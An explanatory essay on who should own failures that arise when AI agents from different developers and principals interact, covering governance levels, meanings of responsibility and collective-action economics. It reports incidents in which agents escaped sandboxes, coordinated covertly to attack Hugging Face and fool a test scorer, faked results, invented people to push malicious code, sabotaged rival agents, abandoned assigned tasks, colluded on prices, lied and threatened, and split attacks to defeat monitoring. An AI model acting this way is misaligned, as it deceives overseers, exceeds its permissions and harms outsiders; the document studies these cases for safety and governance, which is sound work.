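# Assigning responsibility for AI coordination problems that no single developer owns

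## What does it mean for an AI problem to have no owner?

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out multi-step tasks using tools, with limited human input. Most agents run on a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots. Companies now sell agents that write code, answer customers, negotiate with suppliers and pay for goods. Because different companies build them and different people use them, agents increasingly deal with agents that belong to someone else. These interactions can cause harm that no single company or user could have prevented, and it is often unclear whose job it is to prevent it.

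Suppose a clinic needs a new vaccine refrigerator by 1 March, when its old one goes out of service. Its AI purchasing agent finds a supplier's sales agent and fills in an order form with "delivery date: 1 March". The clinic takes this to mean the day the refrigerator arrives, but the supplier's system uses the field for the day the goods leave the warehouse. On 1 March the supplier's system marks the order as delivered, and a third company's payment agent, which is instructed to pay when that happens, sends the money. The refrigerator arrives four days later, and by then the vaccines have spoiled, even though all three agents did what their makers built them to do.

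The clinic had no say over the supplier's vocabulary, and the payment company never saw the order. A more cautious purchasing agent might have asked what the word meant, but nothing in the exchange gave it a reason to. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report funded by the Australian government, describes this kind of failure, in which two organisations can use the same form but attach different meanings to a field such as "deadline" or "authorised". The error goes unnoticed because each agent acts on its own reading. Agents already handle parts of a purchase like the clinic's. Agents from the company Pactum negotiate with suppliers for Walmart, though people still negotiate for the suppliers, and Mastercard launched a service in Australia in January 2026 that lets an agent complete a cardholder's purchase.

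The clinic is the purchasing agent's principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. It is also the deployer, the organisation that puts an agent to work. These roles can belong to different parties. When a shopper uses an app's assistant, the shopper is the principal and the app company is the deployer. The developer is the company that trained the model the agent runs on, and the clinic may never have dealt with it. In a multi-principal interaction, agents act for different principals, often on models from different developers. *MPAC* (2026), a proposed protocol for such agents, adds the condition that no one principal has authority over the others' agents. Within a single company, someone has the authority to settle any conflict, but the clinic and the supplier have to reach agreement, follow a dispute rule they accepted beforehand, or go to an arbiter they both recognise.

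### Failing together

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) classifies multi-agent failures by the agents' goals and by whether anyone wants them to cooperate.

- **Miscoordination:** agents with the same goal fail to fit their actions together. Two self-driving cars both try to clear the road for an ambulance, and one pulls left while the other pulls right.
- **Conflict:** agents with different goals reach an outcome that could have been better for some of them and worse for none. Every diner's assistant books a table at every restaurant in town, so that its user can choose later, and the restaurants fill up with people who will not come.
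- **Collusion:** agents cooperate where they ought to compete. The pricing agents of rival shops each learn that undercutting does not pay, and customers pay more.

The refrigerator is a case of miscoordination, since all the parties wanted it in the clinic on time. Hammond and colleagues expect such failures to ease as agents get better at communicating. They are less hopeful about conflict and collusion, where the harm comes from agents pursuing their goals well, so greater capability may make it worse. Reid and colleagues point out that the deployer usually profits from collusion. The deployer therefore has little reason to look for it.

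Developers cannot find every problem by each testing their own agents, because not every problem comes from a defective agent. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) considered the easiest setting, in which one organisation controls every agent, and still concluded that individually safe agents may not be safe together.

Part of the reason is logical. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) gives a proof based on a very small example. Suppose a forbidden result requires two capabilities, A and B, and one agent has only A while another has only B. Neither can reach the result alone, so each passes its test, but together they can reach it. The example depends on the result requiring both capabilities at once. If every capability followed from some single earlier one, one of the two agents could already have reached alone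 anything the pair could reach, and a test of that agent could have caught it. Hammond and colleagues mention a practical version, in which a cyberattack is split into harmless-looking steps that different models carry out.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) gives a related proof that two agents exchanging messages can form an unsafe pair even if each is safe on every possible input. The paper also notes that a system of agents is itself a larger agent. Someone with all the parts could in principle test that larger agent, but in a multi-principal interaction nobody has them all. Both proofs rule out a guarantee that safe agents will be safe in combination, but they don't establish how often unsafe combinations occur in practice.

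The other part of the reason is about interests, which reasoning about capabilities doesn't address. Each restaurant assistant is aligned in the usual sense that it acts on its user's wishes, and the restaurants fill up because the assistants do this. A developer therefore couldn't prevent the crowding by making the assistants more obedient.

### Where a deployer's control ends

What a deployer can do about such failures depends on the rules that the agents have in common. Reid and colleagues distinguish three levels.

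Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent in the system. If the clinic's stock-keeping agent passes a date to its purchasing agent and the two treat it differently, the clinic can rewrite the form, read both agents' logs and switch either agent off. Fixing the problem may be hard, but the clinic is clearly the one that can do it.

Under federated governance, several organisations put agents into a shared environment and accept common rules, which they write themselves or take from a platform. A marketplace could define "delivery", hold payments for a cooling-off period and require members to test their agents together. A clinic in that marketplace still governs its own agent, but it cannot inspect a supplier's agent or change the marketplace's definitions by itself. Any controls it wants on the supplier's side therefore have to be in the common rules.

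An open environment has no common authority. When the clinic's agent finds a seller on the web, it may be unable to determine whose agent it is dealing with, or whether it is dealing with an agent at all. Reid and colleagues advise deployers to treat every such counterparty as untrusted. A deployer can also narrow what its own agent can do, or adopt voluntary standards for identity and reputation, though the infrastructure for these is still immature. Most failures at this level arise across a whole population of agents, so no single organisation can address them, and for some of the gaps, no existing body is in a position to act.

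A company moves from one level of governance to the next by choosing where to deploy its agents, however technically sophisticated they are. It can also move without noticing. A help desk built for human customers leaves singular governance when a customer sends an agent instead, and an agent on a well-run marketplace leaves federated governance if it follows a seller's link to an outside site.

### Four senses of "responsible"

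The clinic manager's question about who is responsible for the spoiled vaccines has at least four meanings. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) separates them, and *What's my role?* (2024) traces them to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart.

The manager may be asking what caused the loss. Three agents, two meanings of a word and a rule about when to pay caused it together. Reid and colleagues note that the search for a cause can fail because the records are incomplete, or because the decisive step is hard to find in complete records. Better record-keeping helps with both problems, but not when the harm came from many actions that were each reasonable. In that case there was no decisive step, and only the group of agents as a whole caused the harm. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) call the difficulty of holding anyone in such a group to account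 by an old name, the "problem of many hands".

Or the manager may want to know who is to blame, which could be nobody if the clinic, the supplier and the payment company all acted sensibly given what they knew.

Legal liability is a separate question of who has to pay compensation or face a penalty. As Hammond and colleagues explain, it often depends on whether someone failed to take reasonable care. If neither the developer nor the user intended the harm or ought to have expected it, both may escape liability, and courts have so far said little about what people ought to expect of AI agents. Existing law is better prepared for cases where several parties are liable. Under joint and several liability, the clinic could recover the full sum from any one of them and leave them to divide the cost among themselves.

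The last meaning is the task of preventing the harm, which philosophers call role-responsibility. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a study of military teams of people and machines, quotes a plain wording of it: "Whose duty was it (or is it) to do something about this?" *What's my role?* lists ways that assigning a task can go wrong. Two parties may hold the same task, the party that holds it may not have been told, or nobody may hold it. A problem has no owner when nobody holds the task. Appointing a supervisor agent would not give the problem an owner. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* argues that AI systems can have tasks but not duties, because they are neither legal persons nor moral agents. The duty therefore has to rest with a person or an institution.

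People tend to assume that whoever caused a problem should also take the blame, pay for it and stop it from happening again. An opinion piece on drug-resistant infections, the Oxford Martin School's *Who is responsible for anti-microbial resistance?* (2017), argues against that assumption. Farmers, doctors and patients can each say that they did not cause the resistance and so need not help to solve it. This excuse works only if people have to fix only the problems they caused, and if a contribution counts as a cause only when it made a difference by itself. Many philosophers reject both ideas, and everyday practice contradicts at least the first. A town, for example, gives its fire brigade the task of putting out fires the brigade did not start, because the brigade has the engines. But if a body that did not cause a problem does the work of preventing it, the companies that profit from the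 risk may leave that body to pay, so who pays has to be decided separately.

### What an owner needs

An institutional owner is a body with an explicit mandate for the problem, a lasting budget, the power to act on it and a duty to account for results, so naming somebody is not enough.

Suppose a ministry sets up a working group on purchases between agents, and its members meet in their spare time and publish guidelines that bind no one. The group has only a mandate. A university centre with a large research grant has money, at least until the grant runs out, but nobody has asked it to prevent anything and no company has to follow its advice. The operator of a marketplace has more power than either, because it can ban an agent from its platform. But Reid and colleagues remark that such bans come after the damage and cover only the operator's own platform. The operator also has no mandate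 for harm that occurs elsewhere and no duty to explain that harm to anyone.

The duty to account for results is perhaps the easiest test to overlook. A body with the mandate, money and powers to act could still neglect the problem for years if nobody were entitled to ask it why.

Many useful bodies do not own the problems they work on. A lead institution is the one others look to for coordination on a problem, whether or not it passes all four tests of ownership.

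### Public goods, common resources and externalities

An owner's responsibilities would depend on the kind of problem, and economists have names for the relevant kinds.

A public good benefits everyone, whether or not they paid for it, and one person's use leaves no less for others. A street lamp, for example, lights the way even for a neighbour who refused to help pay for it. The shared vocabulary that would have saved the clinic's vaccines is a public good, and so is a public record of failures between agents. Hammond and colleagues expect companies to build some of the tools agents need to work together, such as communication protocols, because these make products more useful and bring in revenue. Tools for reporting and monitoring incidents bring in less revenue, so companies may supply too few of them, which Hammond and colleagues see as a possible case for government support. This is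 a collective-action problem, in which everyone would gain if all contributed, but each gains by leaving the contribution to others.

A common resource is also open to many users, but each use degrades it for the rest, as each catch does in a shared fishing lake. The problem is overuse, rather than the undersupply that affects public goods. Reid and colleagues describe a team of agents that share a daily allowance of calls to an online service. Each agent finishes its own work fastest by using the allowance freely, so the allowance runs out long before the daily reset. Every task then stalls, including those of the agents that made few calls.

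An externality is a harm or benefit to people outside the decision that caused it. A bar's late music keeps the neighbours awake, and a beekeeper's bees pollinate the orchard next door for free. When pricing agents collude, the sellers gain and shoppers who had no part in the arrangement pay more. Tomašev and colleagues propose markets for agents that would tax such externalities, which assumes that somebody has the authority to measure the harm and collect the tax.

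## What has gone wrong when AI agents interact?

The best-documented failures among AI agents happened inside one organisation, mostly on one developer's models. The evidence about agents that act for different people comes from experiments, from pricing software older than today's agents, and from an online forum where outsiders can't tell how much the agents did by themselves.

A failure among many agents can still have an obvious owner. *EAIR* (2026) simulates companies in which several agents make payments. Each agent can stay within its own approval limit while their combined payments exceed the company's cap. Under stronger pressure to perform, the agents paid out more and checked the payment history less. But the company runs all the agents, so it can add up the payments and block the next one. Whether a failure lacks an owner depends on how many developers and principals are involved,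 and on whether any one of them could have seen the problem, could have stopped it and had a duty to do so.

### One company's agents

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software by running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking exercises. It put each agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and intended each to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages in a shared internal software store. Between 8 and 13 July they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI let METR investigate.

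Many of the agents had exercises that were impossible to solve as intended. In its technical report, OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and that these made up 93% of the exercises agents discussed on the message board. The agents kept trying for a passing score, so they looked for ways to fool the automatic scorer. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the scorer worked.

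Together, the agents achieved things that METR judges they could not have achieved separately. Some risked spoiling their own results to run experiments that others could learn from. One agent acted as an organiser and, while it was active, sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. It is less clear that the group corrupted its members. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an article for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson (2026) points out that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

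OpenAI had several chances to notice that its agents were communicating. One of its teams saw agents using a message board in late May. On 27 June a security alert led staff to similar activity in an ExploitGym test, and the on-call responders advised that the test could continue. The agents' traffic brought down the software store on 4 July. OpenAI closed the gaps it had found and resumed testing on 7 July, although the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't appreciate that the agents were communicating or why it mattered.

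When Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July, OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, after its staff found stolen credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced.

OpenAI ran all the agents on two of its own models, so it could read the transcripts, stop the test and change the models. On 25 July it stopped all use of the model that had driven the attack. It also had a duty to act, since it was running the test. Hugging Face could defend its own systems, but it could not see into OpenAI's.

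The investigation depended on having only one company to ask. OpenAI supplied METR with about 1,300 transcripts, and even then METR had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. *MPAC* notes that audit logs normally stay inside one organisation. If the 1,200 agents had belonged to 20 companies, METR would have needed all 20 to cooperate.

Later in July, agents run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, took unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations during a hacking exercise. AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. To measure their full abilities, it gave them internet access and turned off the developers' filters against hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions, spread over 10 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol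 took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press its maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. One agent also posted public messages offering to work with others on the same exercise, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

The serious case involved only Anthropic's model, so Anthropic could change the behaviour in the model itself. AISI could act faster because it was running the agents, and it ended every run within about an hour of discovering the problem on 28 July. But it had no monitoring designed to watch the runs in real time, and it accepts that its setup partly enabled the behaviour. AISI was the agents' only principal and had the duty to contain them, but the last safeguard was the maintainer, who had no part in the test.

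Hackers have already used the kind of split attack that Hammond and colleagues describe. Anderson recounts an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. In that campaign, Claude divided up the work and other Claude agents carried out the pieces, which defeated Anthropic's monitoring. All the pieces that went to Claude still passed through one company's systems. If the hackers had spread them across several developers' models, no developer would have had the complete set to examine.

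### Conflicting instructions

The agents in these incidents had compatible goals. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes experiments in which agents' goals conflict. Three copies of the same Claude model had four hours to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. At first, none knew the others existed. Anthropic ran this experiment 120 times for each model it tested.

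With every model, the agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down rival processes, and disguised their own code as another agent's. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, though the agents often locked each other out first. In most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, one agent shut out the rest or the fight never ended.

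Agents may end a conflict on terms that don't suit their principals. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest over which language made the program perform best, and the losers abandoned their assigned tasks. If the agents had been working for three different companies, two of those companies would have lost their projects under a procedure they had never agreed to.

Anthropic also put three to eight agents in a pricing game and told each to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched prices to the penny by reading the public listings. In another experiment, agents had to get jobs through a queue with limited capacity. When they had no other way to coordinate, they flooded the queue with requests. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

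Copies of a model tend to behave alike, which may explain part of this. In a separate project, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their version of the code the same name. Anthropic expects more variety in real use, where agents will have different backgrounds and presumably won't all be Claudes. That variety might make agents less likely to make the same mistake at once, but it might also make it harder for them to predict one another and arrange a truce.

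The conflicting principals in these experiments were imaginary. Anthropic wrote the instructions, saw every message and could end any run. A developer in that position can also change how its agents are trained, as another case from Anderson shows. In Vending Bench Arena, a simulated contest between vending-machine businesses, Claude lied, threatened rivals and formed illegal cartels. Anthropic attributed this to training on business tasks and training to resist hostile agents. When it left that training out of Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared. Anthropic could not have fixed a competitor's agent in the same way.

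### Agents for different people

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) experiment, AI agents traded on behalf of 69 of the company's employees. Each employee had a budget of $100 and told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell. The agents then haggled in a week-long market without asking them for approval. They struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees afterwards exchanged the actual goods.

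At the same time, Anthropic ran three other versions of the market that existed only for the study. In two of them, each person's agent had an even chance of being Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model at the time, or the smaller Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku on average as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. One broken folding bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

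People represented by the weaker agent, Haiku, did not seem to notice the disadvantage. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their results with Haiku.

These were small losses among volunteers, and no agent had malfunctioned. But the losers could not see what a better agent would have achieved. Anthropic could, because it had run the market several times and assigned the models at random, which no ordinary marketplace does. As both developer and organiser, it could also have given everyone the same model. In a commercial market those powers would belong to different companies, and it is unclear which of them would owe the losers anything. Anthropic writes that the legal and policy frameworks for agents that trade on people's behalf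 do not exist yet.

The best evidence of harm in a real market with separate owners predates LLM agents. Software that automatically sets petrol prices became widely available in Germany in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studied its effect on stations' margins, the gap between what a station pays for fuel and what it charges.

The researchers did not know which stations had bought the software, so they looked for stations whose pricing changed abruptly. Most of these changes came at about the time the software became widely available. Stations also choose whether to adopt the software, and those that do may differ from the rest in other ways that affect their margins. The researchers therefore based their estimates on adoption decisions by headquarters, which depend less on conditions around any one station.

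Margins rose after stations adopted the software, but only at stations with local competitors. If the software had raised margins only by predicting demand better, stations without competitors should have gained too. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only when every station had adopted. In a 2020 working paper, an earlier version of the study, Assad and colleagues estimated that margins in two-station markets rose 28% when both stations adopted, and they found no change when only one did. The pattern suggests that the software weakened competition, though it doesn't show whether anyone intended that.

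Drivers could see the price of petrol but not the reason for it, and the first estimates came out three years after the software spread. In a two-station market, either owner could probably have prevented the increase by not using the software, but the owners were profiting from the higher prices. In a shorter article, two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), raise the possibility that a supplier serving competing stations could act as the hub of a cartel. Such a supplier would also have the power to stop one. Competition authorities have a duty to act against cartels, but a rise in margins doesn't by itself prove that the stations had an agreement.

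Moltbook, a Reddit-like discussion site for AI agents that attracted wide attention in early 2026, brings together agents with many different owners. Many of them run on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) examined posts that urge other agents to act, and found that risky instructions were more likely than others to draw replies enforcing a norm. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026), a review of the early studies, reports that 18.4% of posts urged action and cites a finding that harmful content rose to 67% at the busiest times.

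This is evidence of exposure to bad advice more than of harm. The study of instructions had no records of what agents did after reading a post, so it could not establish whether they followed the instructions. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) adds that public posts cannot show how much of the agents' activity their owners prompted.

Anyone could read what the agents wrote on Moltbook. An owner could disconnect one agent, but only the site's operator could deal with all of them. *Form Without Function* (2026) cites reports that Meta bought the site in March 2026 and that one of its databases had exposed millions of access keys. The exposure put many owners at risk, but securing the database was clearly the operator's job.

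### How much of the risk is shared?

A sceptic could conclude from these cases that there is little need for a new institution. OpenAI and AISI failed to contain their own agents, and Moltbook's operator failed to secure its own database. Other known incidents fit the same description. Anthropic (2026) found four cases in which Claude models had entered other organisations' systems without permission, three by scanning about 141,000 of its own transcripts and the fourth in a set that the scan had missed. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents in which major developers' agents defied their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results. METR wants developers to track such incidents, and independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones. These measures would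 make each developer answer for its own agents without requiring anyone to take charge of interactions between companies.

The record would be full of single-company incidents even if failures between companies were common, because a company can search its own transcripts but nobody can search everyone's. Reid and colleagues observe that when an error passes from one organisation's agent to another's, neither organisation can trace its full path. The record would look the same if such failures were rare, so counting known incidents can't show how common they are.

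Tests could settle more of it, but few cover agents from different companies. Anderson looked at system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, and found almost no tests of agents in groups apart from Vending Bench Arena and some basic tests for Claude Opus 5. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) similarly criticizes research benchmarks for evaluating agents that work for one principal. It tested agents serving different principals and identified 20 ways they failed. With every model and setup, agents accepted one another's assertions and denials without checking them, much as the clinic's purchasing agent accepted a delivery date. A good overall score could also hide one agent's failure.

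Putting several agents in a test is not enough to show that interaction caused a failure. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security research on multi-agent systems, describes 15 evaluations in which an attack succeeded but nobody could tell whether it would have worked just as well with a single principal. The survey recommends that, where possible, researchers run a matched comparison of the same attack with one principal and with several.

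Anthropic compared groups of four agents with a single agent on decisions such as whom to hire. It divided the facts within each group so that the evidence all four agents shared pointed to the wrong choice. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. With most models, groups chose correctly in only 17% to 36% of 400 trials, because agents didn't mention decisive facts or the others weren't swayed by them. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time. Interaction clearly caused the groups' errors. However, all the agents were trying to find the right answer, so the results don't show what would happen if one of them worked for a candidate.

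That difference in interests is the main reason to doubt that better models will be enough. Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, imagine a hundred fishing boats that receive a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, while the other ten carry on and catch fish. The careful captains lose a day's income and have less reason to turn back next time. Agents that hold back could lose out to less scrupulous ones in the same way, which would pressure their developers to make them less careful. Bariach and Law present this as an argument, not a finding. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, expect such encounters to become more common because, on present trends, an economy of trading agents will develop unplanned and closely tied to the human one.

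How much a careful developer can do alone depends on the kind of failure. In the two-station petrol markets, one station without the software was enough to keep margins from rising, which protected customers at both stations. Restraint by one developer achieves much less when the problem is overuse. An agent in Anthropic's queue that limited its own requests would still have waited behind millions of others.

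## Why do shared problems go unowned, and what changes that?

Olson (1965) argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* that a group with a shared interest, such as the users of an overloaded queue, won't necessarily act on it, even if all the members are rational and agree on what they want. Many social scientists had previously assumed that such a group would act.

Someone who contributes to a shared benefit bears the whole burden of the contribution but receives only a fraction of the benefit it produces. That person also benefits from other members' contributions whether or not they contribute themselves. In a large group the fraction is tiny, so each member does best by contributing nothing. Olson concluded that a large group will not act in its common interest unless someone compels the members or rewards them individually for taking part. He called these penalties and rewards selective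 incentives.

One of his examples was American politics. Millions of people wanted the Democrats to win in the 1920s, yet the party had no national headquarters between 1924 and 1928. In the same decade, more than 500 organisations, each representing a much smaller part of the population, had permanent lobbies in Washington.

### Ten companies and a monitoring service

Suppose ten deployers could share a service that watches for failures between their agents. The service would cost $30 million a year and be worth $8 million a year to each deployer, or $80 million in all. No deployer could be excluded from the benefit for not paying, because a failure that the service stops early never spreads to any of the ten.

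No company will buy the service alone, since it would lose $22 million a year. Three companies splitting it would also lose money, because each would pay $10 million for something worth $8 million. If four split it, each would pay $7.5 million and come out $500,000 ahead. But the six that paid nothing would each be $8 million ahead, so every company would prefer to be one of the six.

The ten might start by agreeing to pay $3 million each. If one then withdrew, the other nine would still find the service worth buying at $3.3 million each, and the one that left would save $3 million. Other companies could reason the same way and leave until only four were paying. Those four would have a reason to stay, because any further withdrawal would end the service. The difficulty is deciding which four should pay. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* points out, a subgroup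 that could afford to pay for everyone has a collective-action problem of its own, and it can't punish the others by stopping its payments without hurting itself. Each year without the service costs the ten companies a combined $50 million in lost benefit.

An agreement that took effect only if all ten signed would prevent this unravelling. Olson considered a similar rule for large organisations and expected it to fail, because any member could withhold consent until the others paid it.

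Olson's exception is a group in which one member gains enough to pay alone. That member has reason to buy the benefit for everyone if its own gain is greater than the full cost. In the example of ten equal companies, each would gain $8 million from a service that costs $30 million, so none will buy it. If one of them gained $35 million instead, it would buy the service and the other nine would use it for nothing. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small, and apologized for the moral overtones.

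The large company would still buy too little. Suppose a better version cost another $5 million a year and was worth an extra $3 million to the large company and $1 million to each of the others. The improvement would be worth $12 million in all, but the company paying the bill would turn it down.

Even a member that could profitably pay alone may not do so. The economist Scott Barrett discusses the campaign against smallpox in the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). Eradicating smallpox saved the United States about $150 million a year, mostly because it could stop vaccinating. International aid to the campaign totaled $98 million over about ten years. The United States could therefore have covered the aid alone and recovered the money within a year, yet voluntary contributions were meager and the campaign nearly failed. Barrett suspects that countries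 did not think about eradication in terms of their own gain. Another possibility, which Olson had allowed for, is that each member that could pay waits for another to do it, though he doubted that they would all keep making this mistake for long.

The ten equal companies are what Olson called an intermediate group. No member will fund the shared benefit alone, but the group is small enough for members to notice who isn't contributing. Such a group may get its shared benefit, but only with some organisation. In a very large group, nobody notices when one member doesn't contribute. Each member also gets a smaller share of the benefit, a few members are less likely to gain enough to fund it for everyone, and organising costs more. Olson ended his book with the groups that "suffer in silence", including taxpayers, consumers and migrant farm workers. Shoppers who each pay slightly more because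 pricing agents have colluded would be another such group.

In an appendix added in 1971, Olson accepted that a leader can sometimes change the outcome. In a small group, a person everyone trusts may be able to save months of bargaining by proposing how to divide the costs. This wouldn't work in a very large group, where the leader has to find a selective incentive.

People are not always as selfish as Olson's theory assumes. Ostrom notes that it came to be known as the "zero contribution thesis", and experiments have found much less free riding than it predicts. Olson himself thought it of little use for studying churches and charities. It probably fits companies better, since they have to justify their spending to shareholders. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues) applies the theory to AI developers, who pay for safety measures themselves while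 much of the benefit goes to others. The paper adds that a powerful state might gain enough from AI safety to provide some of it alone, although states that act without coordinating could end up racing one another.

### The total, the best and the weakest

The ten companies pool their money, and all that matters is whether the total reaches $30 million. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that contributions can combine in other ways.

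Some benefits depend on the sum of everyone's efforts. A tonne of carbon dioxide saved in Peru helps the climate as much as a tonne saved in Poland, and restraint in a shared queue adds up in the same way. Other benefits depend on the single best effort. Once researchers in the United States had worked out how to make a polio vaccine, the knowledge was available to everyone, and less successful attempts elsewhere added nothing. A reliable method for detecting collusion among pricing agents would work the same way. Still other benefits depend on the weakest effort. A village is only as safe from flooding as the lowest stretch of its dyke. Similarly, if online marketplaces accepted one another's identity checks for agents, a fraudster could enter all of them through the one that checked least.

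Free riding makes least sense when the weakest effort decides the result. If nine villagers build their stretches of the dyke two metres high and the tenth stops at one metre, the tenth villager's house floods too. The main danger is mistrust, because anyone who expects a neighbour to build low has no reason to build high. When only the best effort counts, everyone except the most successful contributor has wasted their money, so each has a reason to wait for someone else. Hirshleifer showed that groups fall least short of the ideal amount when the weakest effort counts, further short when the sum counts, and furthest short when only the best effort counts. Harrison and Hirshleifer tested the theory in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* on people who contributed in turn, and the results strongly supported it.

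Barrett is more hopeful about best efforts and less hopeful about weakest efforts. One country will supply a best-effort benefit if its own gain exceeds the cost, whatever the others do. Resources' *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods* gives the extreme case of an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 25 years, where the incentive to pay for deflecting it would be overwhelming. Barrett's view is compatible with Hirshleifer's result, which concerns how much of a benefit people provide compared with the ideal. Barrett asks whether anyone will provide it at all, which depends on whether someone has a large enough stake. Polio threatened a rich country, whereas malaria mostly harms poor ones, none of which gains enough from a vaccine to pay for developing it alone.

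Hirshleifer's result for problems where the outcome depends on the weakest effort assumes that everyone can do their part. But some countries could not afford to eliminate smallpox, and a single failure would have undone the work of the others.

Each type of benefit therefore needs a different kind of institution. When the benefit depends on everyone's combined effort, each party is tempted to leave the work to others, so an agreement needs a means of enforcement. Barrett's model for this is the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, which restricted trade with countries that stayed out. A 1990 amendment added payments to cover developing countries' extra costs of complying. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change had no comparable penalty, and the United States never ratified it.

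A best-effort benefit needs somebody to fund one good provider, and often an agreement on how to share the cost. About 20 European countries were sharing the cost of the physics laboratory CERN when Barrett wrote. Penalizing others for not providing the same benefit would achieve little, since one such laboratory is enough.

An institution that provides a weakest-effort benefit has to reach every participant and help those that can't manage alone. A treaty does little good if the disease survives in a country that didn't sign. Barrett suggests this may explain an unusual rule in the World Health Organization (WHO) constitution, under which health regulations bind every member state that does not explicitly reject them.

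Some shared benefits need coordination but no enforcement. Gibraltar began driving on the right in 1929 to reduce accidents in traffic with Spain, without being threatened into it. A common meaning for "delivery date" would probably spread in the same way once enough suppliers used it, because a company that kept its own definition would mostly hurt itself. The risk is that everyone settles on a poor standard and then finds it too hard to change. Some economists believe this happened with the QWERTY keyboard.

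One problem can contain several of these types. In *Analyzing antimicrobial resistance as a series of collective action problems*, Weldon, Liddell and colleagues (2024) found at least nine within drug resistance. They criticise researchers who call the effectiveness of antibiotics a public good, because it is a common resource that each use can reduce for everyone else. The label matters because it affects whether a policy should pay for more of something or limit its use. Interactions between AI agents will probably need several remedies too, since agreeing on a shared vocabulary, showing restraint in a queue and checking identities are different types of problem.

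### Who ought to act?

These theories explain why nobody volunteers, but not who ought to have the task. Assigning it to whoever was responsible for the harm is hard when many people contributed, a difficulty known as the problem of many hands. Thompson (1980), a political theorist, described it in governments, where many officials contribute to each decision in different ways.

Braham and van Hees distinguish two versions of the problem. In a responsibility void, several people's actions together produce an outcome for which none of them is responsible. When responsibility is fragmented, different people are responsible for different features of the outcome. The loss of the clinic's vaccines is a responsibility void if all three companies acted reasonably. Responsibility is fragmented if the supplier should answer for an ambiguous form and the payment company for a careless rule about when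 to pay, but neither for the whole loss.

In *Designing Responsibility* (2017), Thompson rejects the excuse that someone else would have done the same thing, because if it cleared one person it would clear everyone involved. By that reasoning, a shop whose pricing agent colludes could not defend itself by saying that its rivals' agents would have raised prices anyway. But Thompson accepts that blame has a limit, because even after investigators have assigned all the fault they can find, the harm is often much larger than the mistakes that led to it.

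His remedy is to appoint overseers before the next disaster and charge them with finding and correcting flaws in how the organisation works. If they neglect this, everyone will know whom to hold responsible. The overseers must be independent and also know the organisation well, but these requirements conflict because inside knowledge often comes from friendships with the people under scrutiny. Someone must also have the authority to appoint them. No single manager has authority over the clinic, the supplier and the payment company, so they would have to create the post by contract or a government would have to create it for them.

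The political philosopher David Miller starts from the harm and asks who has a special obligation to put it right. In *Distributing Responsibilities* (2001), he argues that several kinds of connection to the victims can create this obligation. According to Dzah, who wrote a thesis on Miller's theory, his later book *National Responsibility and Global Justice* (2007) lists six such grounds and gives them equal weight. *Distributing States' Duties* (Collins 2016) briefly defines each, and in the refrigerator case different grounds make different parties responsible.

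| Ground | Whom it picks out | In the refrigerator case |
|---|---|---|
| Causation | Anyone who contributed to the harm | The supplier, whose system used the date for dispatch |
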